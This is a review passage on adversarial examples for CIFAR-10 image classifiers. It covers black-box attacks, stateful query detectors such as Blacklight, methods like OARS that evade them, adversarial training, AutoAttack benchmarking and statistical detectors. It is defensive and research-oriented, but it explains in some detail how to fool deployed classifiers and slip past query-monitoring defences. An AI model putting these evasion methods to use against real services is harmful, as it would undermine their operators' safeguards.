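The L∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel moves up or down by the full ε. At each step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets all the values in the square to either ε above or ε below the original. Nearly every value therefore stays at the edge of the budget throughout. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 18 pixels on a side to single pixels with the CIFAR-10 settings.

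Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network combines the values in small square patches, and a square change fully covers more of these patches than any other shape of the same area. In a test on ImageNet, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search method, against two defended classifiers, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to 20,000 queries per image. Accuracy fell to 0.2% on one and 7.2% on the other. A single run of PGD, with full access to the parameters, reduced accuracy to 2.8% and 27.0%. Both defences distort the gradients without making the classifier robust, a problem known as gradient masking. This does not mislead random search, which uses no gradients. With 100 restarts, PGD outperformed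 Square Attack, reducing accuracy to 0.0% and 1.7%. Croce and Hein included Square Attack as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

The one-pixel attack also searches with scores, but limits L0 to a single pixel, which can take any colour. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the attacker starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and repeatedly combines them into new candidates, keeping those that do better. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found a successful pixel for 68.36% of test images in the version of CIFAR-10 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. That figure overstates the attack's success on the original dataset, for which *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives their success rates as 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% on three networks,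 compared with 63% to 72% on Kaggle's version.

### Working from the label alone

A service that returns only labels gives the attacker much less information. Almost every small change to a clean image leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes help.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and his co-authors, starts with an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as random noise, and moves it toward the original image while keeping the label wrong. For a targeted attack, it starts with any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

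In each round, the attacker first takes a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step toward the original and checks again. The attacker discards any step that restores the correct label, so the image follows a random walk along the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones. The attacker also adjusts the step length. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so if far fewer do, the steps are probably too long.

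The final images are as close to the originals as those from attacks with full access. On the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner had used, the median L2 distance works out at 0.13, compared with 0.15 for C&W on default settings and 0.13 for DeepFool. (The last figure is surprising, since Carlini and Wagner had measured an average of 0.85 for DeepFool. Brendel and his co-authors used a newer implementation and reported medians, which a few bad cases hardly affect, so the earlier figure may make DeepFool look worse than it is.)

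The drawback is the number of queries, many of which the walk wastes on steps that it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to learn from the failures as well. Their attacker first finds a point almost exactly on the boundary by binary search between a mislabelled image and the original. The next step is to add B small random changes u₁, …, u_B to that point and record φ = +1 for each one that gives a wrong label and φ = −1 for each one that gives the right label. The average

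(1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

approximates the direction of the gradient, with δ setting the size of the changes. This works only near the boundary. Anywhere else all the labels would agree, and the average would be noise.

The attacker then moves in the estimated direction, halving the step until the classifier mislabels the image, and searches for the boundary again. The number of random changes starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds. Even so, after 1,000 queries about 70% of the adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 were within 8/255 of the original. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. The table gives the median L∞ distance in brightness levels for a 20-layer network.

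| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 32 | 27 | 4.8 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 97 | 74 | 9.7 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 34 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

Withholding the scores therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Feng and colleagues report that online classifiers usually charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so even a targeted attack using 5,000 queries would cost less than $8.

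### Detectors that keep a history

Nearly all the queries in such an attack are slight variations on one image, and ordinary customers rarely send queries like that. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of harmless images. A defender can therefore look for such a series of queries instead of judging each image alone.

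*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this sort. A neural network condenses each query into a short list of numbers, and the detector measures the query's average distance from the 50 most similar queries from the same account. If the distance is too small, the service bans the account. An attacker can get around the ban by opening more accounts. Feng and colleagues succeeded on 98% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images by spreading ordinary attacks over 2 to 21 accounts.

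Blacklight, from Li and colleagues, compares each query with those from all accounts. To do this quickly, it turns every image into a fingerprint of 50 numbers:

1. It rounds each colour value into a bin 50 levels wide, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image out in a line and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
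3. It puts each window through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. Identical windows give identical numbers, while a change in any one value gives an unrelated number. A secret random value, the salt, prevents attackers from computing the hashes themselves.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes and rejects the query if more than 25 of them also occur in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

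In a rough calculation that assumes evenly spread colour values, moving every value by one level pushes one in 50 into a different bin. About two-thirds of the windows stay unchanged, and about 33 of the 50 hashes match, which is enough to reject the query. Moving every value by four levels leaves fewer than a fifth of the windows unchanged, so only about nine hashes match and the query is not rejected.

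In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected every attack and falsely flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless images. On CIFAR-10, it detected four of the five attacks within 2 to 6 queries on average and rejected at least 96% of their queries. Against Boundary Attack, which starts from an image unlike the original, it needed 28 queries and rejected 69% of the attack's queries. No attacker who continued despite the rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries.

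Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about Blacklight. Some added noise of a fixed size to every query, or shifted and rotated the images. Some of these attacks still found adversarial examples when nothing blocked their queries, but Blacklight detected every attack while it was running. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the database to be cleared each day would have needed about three years. None of these attackers used the rejections to work out how much noise would avoid detection.

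A query history also doesn't help detect a transferred image, which arrives in a single query. Training a substitute model can show up in the history, because some methods send the target many nearly identical images to label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) mentions history-based detectors for that case. But an attacker who already has suitable training data can skip those queries.

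### Learning from the rejections

An attacker can infer from a rejection that the last query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues use this in a method called oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). The attacker first sends copies of the image with different amounts of noise to find the smallest amount that the service usually accepts. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack, with its noise and steps enlarged to match. When the service rejects a query, the attacker draws another at random and sends that instead. Larger steps make the gradient estimates less accurate, but they remain good enough for the attack.

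Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks, including NES, Square Attack, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and ran each on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary versions never succeeded against Blacklight. With OARS, they succeeded on 81% to 99% of the images, using between 145 and 3,302 queries on average. NES reached 99% with about 1,540 queries, roughly 640 more than it needed against an undefended classifier. The extra queries would cost less than a dollar. The allowed change was again 0.05 for the L∞ attacks, and success at 8/255 would presumably be lower or take more queries.

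Adjusting the detector didn't help much. When Feng and colleagues lowered how similar two images had to be for Blacklight to reject them, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Changing the size of the windows or bins left success rates at 80% or more, and adding a second detector with a different kind of fingerprint left them between 63% and 95%. A service could instead hide its rejections by returning random labels, but then an attacker might get a wrong label just by sending the same clean image twice.

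*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that measuring any detector's trade-off between security and accuracy on clean images requires an attacker who adapts to the detector. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack that also evades Blacklight. The attack randomises its queries, and Blacklight detected none of its runs on ImageNet.

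### Looking at how the scores change over time

A stricter detector flags more harmless customers, because some of them send near-identical images, such as successive frames from a security camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose a second check to distinguish these customers from attackers. It uses changes in the class probabilities ("soft labels") across queries, which the defender can see even if customers can't. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, and the probability of the original class tends to drift. For camera frames, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a trend.

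Their detector first groups similar queries into series, much as Blacklight does, but with bins 80 levels wide and some random rounding to make the threshold harder to find. Once a series contains 15 queries, the detector tracks the probability of the class predicted for the first image and applies a standard statistical test for correlation over time. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 attack series and 300 harmless ones, it flagged all of the attacks and none of the harmless series. Blacklight also flagged all of the attacks, but it flagged 197 harmless series too, including every one from a camera.

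Lee and colleagues conclude that OARS is no threat to this detector, because the noise needed to get past it ruins the attack. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, OARS settled on noise with a standard deviation of 4.0 levels for Boundary Attack, close to the rough estimate above. Against the new detector, it settled on 8.1, and the noise also doubled for HopSkipJump. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that OARS does produce adversarial examples, but only with a substantial amount of noise. In their results, though, it had no successes against the new detector within 50,000 queries.

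The experiment is weak evidence for either version. It covered two attacks on 20 images per dataset and left out NES and Square Attack, with which OARS had reached 99% and 93% against Blacklight. The bigger problem is that OARS also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so the results there cannot show that the new detector is better. Feng and colleagues had reported 98% with Boundary Attack and 82% with HopSkipJump, so the attacks in this experiment may have been poorly tuned. Lee and colleagues' HopSkipJump needed at least 20,000 queries with no detector, while Feng and colleagues' version averaged 1,615 with Blacklight running. The ImageNet results are more informative, because OARS beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images there and never beat the new detector.

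Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against the similarity check, and their experiments included no attempt to defeat the probability check. The detector raises an alarm only if both checks do, so an attacker needs to evade just one. The probability check depends on the order of the queries, which the attacker partly controls. For example, the attacker can send the hundred or more noisy copies used for a single gradient estimate in any order, mixed with harmless images similar enough to join the same series. Whether that would hide the drift is an open question.

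## How much accuracy do CIFAR-10 classifiers keep under attack?

A service that can't reliably detect adversarial images can still try to label them correctly. On the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, an ordinary, undefended network labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8/255. The best classifiers now label about three-quarters of the images correctly under the same limit, and nearly all of them rely on adversarial training.

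### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

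min over θ of: average over (x, y) of [ max of J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 ]

The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack. Nobody can solve it exactly, so the trainer approximates it, usually with ten steps of PGD. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the old perturbations may no longer fool the updated network.

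Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. FGSM would save most of this computation because it needs only one gradient, but the network may then learn to resist only FGSM, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training with a budget of 12/255 produced a network with 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a stronger attack. Two newer one-step methods avoided catastrophic overfitting, but their accuracy under attack was only 30% and 32%.

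Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers averaged 87.5% on clean images, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. That comparison is harsh because the best ordinary classifier also has a better design. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. Only 41 of these comparisons used exactly the same design, but they gave almost the same gap, 7.9 points.

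Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more on unusual images than on ordinary ones. On 1,000 test images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the undefended network and 31.1% for an adversarially trained one from 2019. Fog is a bad case, though, and adversarial training improves average accuracy across the types of image corruption they test.

Trainers can partly control the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and many do so with TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images differ. A larger β normally lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. But for one network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025),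 raising β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

Adversarial training has remained the baseline because it holds up when other researchers attack it. Croce and colleagues say the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues have survived many thorough evaluations. Researchers have tried new attacks on these two so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them. Many rival defences only mask their gradients. An adversarially trained network has gradients that attackers can use, but attacks that follow them still fail on many images.

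### AutoAttack

Testing with PGD alone can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network kept 51.3% accuracy under fifty-step PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks.

Its main component is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first steps have size 2ε, long enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after step 22 and then at shrinking intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the last check left the step size unchanged. It then returns to the best image so far. This makes the search broad at first and finer later. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous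 move, which keeps the search from zigzagging.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. To cover that case, Croce and Hein also run it with a loss of their own, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −( Z(x)ᵧ − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, and the numerator is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. For the cat image with logits 4, 2 and 1, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) ≈ −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would leave the loss unchanged, so a defender cannot hide the gradient by rescaling them. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and rises above 0 when it is misclassified. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because dividing by the lead over the second-highest would give exactly −1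 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attacker nothing to increase.

The standard version uses a targeted form of this loss and tries each of the nine wrong labels. AutoAttack then runs FAB, a minimum-distance attack. Like DeepFool, FAB steps toward a linear estimate of the boundary, but it also keeps pulling the image back toward the original. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, comes last. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

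In a small example from Croce and colleagues, a classifier from 2019 labels 46 of 50 test images correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct (58%). APGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, and APGD with an untargeted DLR loss then causes one more error, leaving 26 (52%).

PGD can be nearly as strong as AutoAttack with a well-chosen loss. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, forty steps of PGD with a logit-based loss from Carlini and Wagner usually give a robust accuracy about 1 percentage point higher than AutoAttack does, and PGD uses much less computation. AutoAttack's advantage is that researchers can run it with the same settings and compare their results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

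### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate CIFAR-10 tables for the L∞ budget of 8/255 and the L2 budget of 0.5. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves and accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- **The gradients are generally not zero.** A classifier that first rounds the colour values, for example, responds to small changes in sudden jumps or not at all, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow.
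- **The same image always gives the same output.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because the classifier may label an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- **The classifier doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is difficult or very expensive.

Defences that break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. The rules could still exclude a good defence, and Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence.

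A 2024 defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" applies random changes to each image before classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's loss had so many small peaks and dips that ordinary gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. The researchers smoothed the loss by averaging it over many runs, and reported that an adaptive attack then cut accuracy to near zero. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack code had exceeded the perturbation budget, in one example by a factor of ten. This error invalidates the near-zero figure, but not the evidence that the gradients were misleading.

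Sabre, a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2024, reportedly reduced the success rate of the best attacks at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under attack than without one. A correct test can't produce that result, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Sabre's designers had not tried any adaptive attacks.

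AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets the rules. It displays a warning when its result may be unreliable, and RobustBench accepts lower figures from other attacks. Bunzel lists a modified copy of Bartoldson's largest network as the most robust of the 98 classifiers, with 75.28% accuracy under attack. The table from Croce and colleagues, which gives the lowest accuracy found under any attack, lists 73.10% for the same network, presumably because another attack did better than AutoAttack. The unmodified network has 73.71%, so the modification that seemed to help may have made the network slightly less robust.

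RobustBench covers only classifiers that label every image, so it excludes systems that reject some images. There seems to be no leaderboard of similar standing for detectors.

### Progress since 2017

Extra training images account for much of the improvement since the first adversarially trained classifiers. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs, used a classifier to predict their labels and reached 59.53% accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with a larger network and up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. With Carmon's network design they reached 67.31%, so better data and training added nearly 8 points and the larger network another 3.4. Peng and colleagues then redesigned the network and gained only 0.38 points.

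| Year | Classifier | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Undefended network | None | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD during training | 87.3% | 45.8% (twenty-step PGD) |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
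| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | More data, better-chosen network size | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The highest comparable accuracy from 2025 or 2026 appears to be Wu and colleagues' 74.97% under AutoAttack. This result isn't on the leaderboard, whose newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's July 2026 study date from 2024. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Such networks need a lot of data. Under forty-step PGD, a smaller version kept 56.9% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 73.8% when nine-tenths of its training images were synthetic. Longer training also helped. The large version reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

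Its clean accuracy is one percentage point higher than that of the undefended network in the table, but well below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifiers. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Wu and colleagues reached 86.06%, compared with 84.97% for the leaderboard's top entry.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a higher L∞ accuracy, 76.4%, but under a different test. The method replaces the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that measures how far an image's features are from typical features of each class. It computes those typical features partly from the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on which images it is batched with. The evaluation used APGD on two substitutes for the modified network, then Square Attack on the modified network itself, instead of the standard AutoAttack. The original network scored 74.1% under the same test, so the new layer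 raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

### How far more data and computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted formulas to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

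L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but E remains. The estimates of E were about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas also show how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. According to them, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than theirs.

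Getting close to the 90% limit would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from their own best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations, and assumes the same type of network and training method. A year later, the vision transformer beat their record by only 1.3 points.

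### How people score on the same images

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label them. The people got about 64% right on average. If the people and GPT-4 also correctly labelled every image that the network got right, the people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted limit, and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

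The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but three people from the research team are a very small sample. The images were also designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against an attack aimed at them. People scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the same images but still got more than a tenth of those wrong, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes.

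Some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the true label therefore fails for some images, at least when the attacker targets a robust network.

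Invalid images, which people can no longer recognise, account for only part of the network's errors. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which leaves the network about 17 points behind.

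## Can adversarial images be recognised by their statistics or by the network's activations?

Even the best robust classifiers misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A detector could reject attacked images instead of labelling them, but only if something distinguishes them from ordinary images. The difference might show in the image itself, since an attack adds a pattern that no camera produced. It might also show in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, since the attack has pushed them toward a wrong label.

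Some defenders train a model to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. Others measure what is normal for clean images and reject any image too far from it, although several of them also use adversarial examples to tune the final decision. The scores in their papers come mostly from zero-knowledge attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and many of these detectors later failed against attackers who did.

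### Training on examples of attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels one ordinary test image in twenty, and those images come from the same source as the training images, so a wrong label doesn't show that an image comes from a different distribution. Even if the two distributions differ, they may overlap so much that a single image provides little evidence of which one it came from.

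The detector is an extra class in the classifier, which would be the eleventh on CIFAR-10. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier and computes adversarial examples for its training images. The defender then trains a new classifier on both sets, labelling every attacked image "adversarial". Adversarial examples make up a third of each training batch.

Grosse and colleagues tried this on MNIST, Android malware and medical data, but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the new classifier put more than 99% of FGSM images and 84% of JSMA images in the extra class. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

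In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to classify images as clean or adversarial. They report over 99% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner write that neither design came with a claim of robustness on CIFAR-10. They rebuilt both and confirmed that the detectors catch nearly all FGSM and JSMA images, but with C&W images on CIFAR-10, both raised far too many false alarms.

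### Training on the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, gave their detector the classifier's activations instead of the pixels. The classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet) with 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They attached a small convolutional network to one of its inner layers to estimate the probability that the image is adversarial. To train this detector, they computed an adversarial version of each of 45,000 training images. They froze the classifier's parameters, so the detector could not affect the classifier's accuracy.

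The tests used FGSM and the L∞ and L2 versions of both BIM and DeepFool. The L∞ budgets for FGSM and BIM were 1 to 4 brightness levels. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that cut it below 10%. That is impressive for changes nobody can see, but it may not be good enough to use, because a 90% accurate detector that makes both kinds of mistake equally often rejects one clean image in ten.

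The detector usually worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer worked best.

A defender also has to guess which attack to train on. Detectors trained on BIM recognised FGSM well and DeepFool fairly well. Those trained on FGSM did badly on BIM, and those trained on DeepFool did badly on the other attacks. Detectors trained on small perturbations generalised to large ones, but not vice versa.

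Metzen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. This region is often pictured as a curved surface. If the boundary between two classes runs close to the surface and nearly parallel to it, a short step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary. A detector could learn the directions of those steps, but it would then recognise a new attack only if that attack moved images in similar directions.

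A detector can score poorly because its training failed, even when the attack leaves a detectable trace. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on L2 BIM images with a small budget did no better than guessing, but another trained on images with three times that budget recognised the small-budget images with 78% accuracy.

*SafetyNet* (2017) describes a detector that reduces the activations of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet to a coarse code and then classifies the code. Against FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, it did about as well as Metzen's design when trained and tested on the same attack, and was more reliable when tested on an attack it hadn't been trained on.

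Dense Layer Analysis, a later design from Sperl and colleagues, uses only the classifier's dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The defender runs clean and adversarial images through the classifier, records the dense-layer activations and trains a second network to tell the two sets apart. Sperl and colleagues tested it with five attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported that its lowest accuracy against any of them was 73.9%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later evaded it, as they describe in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

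### Principal components

A detector trained on attacks may recognise only those attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead proposed a simple property that might distinguish adversarial images in general from natural ones. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, called components, along which a collection of images varies, and orders them from most variation to least. Each CIFAR-10 image can then be described by 3,072 coefficients, one for each component.

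Natural images vary mostly in broad patterns of light and colour, so their coefficients on the last principal components tend to be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel hypothesised that adversarial perturbations put unusual weight on these components. Carlini and Wagner tested this by comparing the average absolute value of each coefficient in clean images and in C&W images. The last coefficients differed on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They attributed the difference on MNIST to the black margins around the digits. The last 74 of the 784 components consist almost entirely of margin pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training digits.

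Li and Li applied PCA to the outputs of the network's convolutional layers. A simple linear classifier examines the components at each layer, and the system accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. They tested this cascade on ImageNet with the attack Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The first stage alone caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms.

A cascade needs a false-alarm rate close to zero at every stage, because false alarms accumulate. Ten independent stages that each wrongly reject 5% of clean images would together reject 40% of them. When Carlini and Wagner tried the cascade on CIFAR-10 with C&W images, the first stage alone raised too many false alarms for the later stages to be useful.

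### Comparing whole sets of images

A difference too small to show in one image may show in the average of many. Grosse and colleagues used this idea in a second method, based on a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares a set of suspicious images with a set of clean ones, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. They chose the Gaussian kernel, which can be written

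k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²)

This equals 1 when the images are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For a clean set X and a suspicious set Y, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how similar the images within each set are to one another, and the last measures how similar the images in one set are to those in the other. If both sets come from the same source, the terms nearly cancel.

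Grosse and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times to estimate how much the discrepancy varies by chance. They concluded that the two sets had different sources if chance alone would produce a value at least as large as the one observed less than 5% of the time. They counted an attack as detected at a given set size only if the test succeeded in all 200 repetitions. On MNIST, detection took 50 images for FGSM with a budget of 0.275 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 100 for JSMA. They reported no result for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's test failed to detect C&W images even with a set of 10,000.

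The test also responds to changes unrelated to an attack. Clean MNIST test digits had a discrepancy of 0.105 from the training set, and FGSM with a budget of 0.07 raised it to 0.281. Mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, and blurring them raised it to 1.021, compared with 0.603 for FGSM at the larger budget.

A positive result also doesn't show which images are adversarial. An attacker who mixes only a few adversarial images into thousands of ordinary ones would barely change the averages. Researchers still work on the approach, and *USAD* (2026) describes MMD as its predominant statistic.

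### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

A defender can use the same kernel to score a single image by comparing it with the training images of one class. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that an attack pushes an image off the data manifold. When the classifier labels an attacked photograph of a cat "frog", the image has left the region of cats but may not have reached the region of real frogs. The detector therefore measures how many training images of frogs lie nearby.

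It measures distance in the last hidden layer, where the network has already separated the classes, and not in the pixels. If φ(x) is the list of activations in that layer, t is the label that the classifier gives to x, and X_t is the set of training images of class t, the density is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

with the sum running over all images xᵢ in X_t. The detector rejects an image if its density is below a threshold.

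Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units, σ is 1, and the training set contains three frogs, with activations (4, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 2). A new photograph of a frog has activations (4, 1.5). Its squared distances to the three are 0.25, 1.25 and 0.25, so the kernel values are 0.78, 0.29 and 0.78, and the density is their average, 0.61. An adversarial image of a cat that the classifier also labels "frog" has activations (3, 0). Its squared distances are 2, 5 and 5, so the kernel values are 0.135, 0.007 and 0.007, and the density is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector would accept the frog and reject the cat.

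The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is too small, even real images of frogs look far from the training images, and if it is too large, all images look close to each other.

Density fails when an adversarial image lies very near the training images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues combined it with a second measure, the network's uncertainty when some of its units are randomly switched off. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the two measures. In the test, they counted images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations as clean, so that the detector could not succeed merely by recognising noise.

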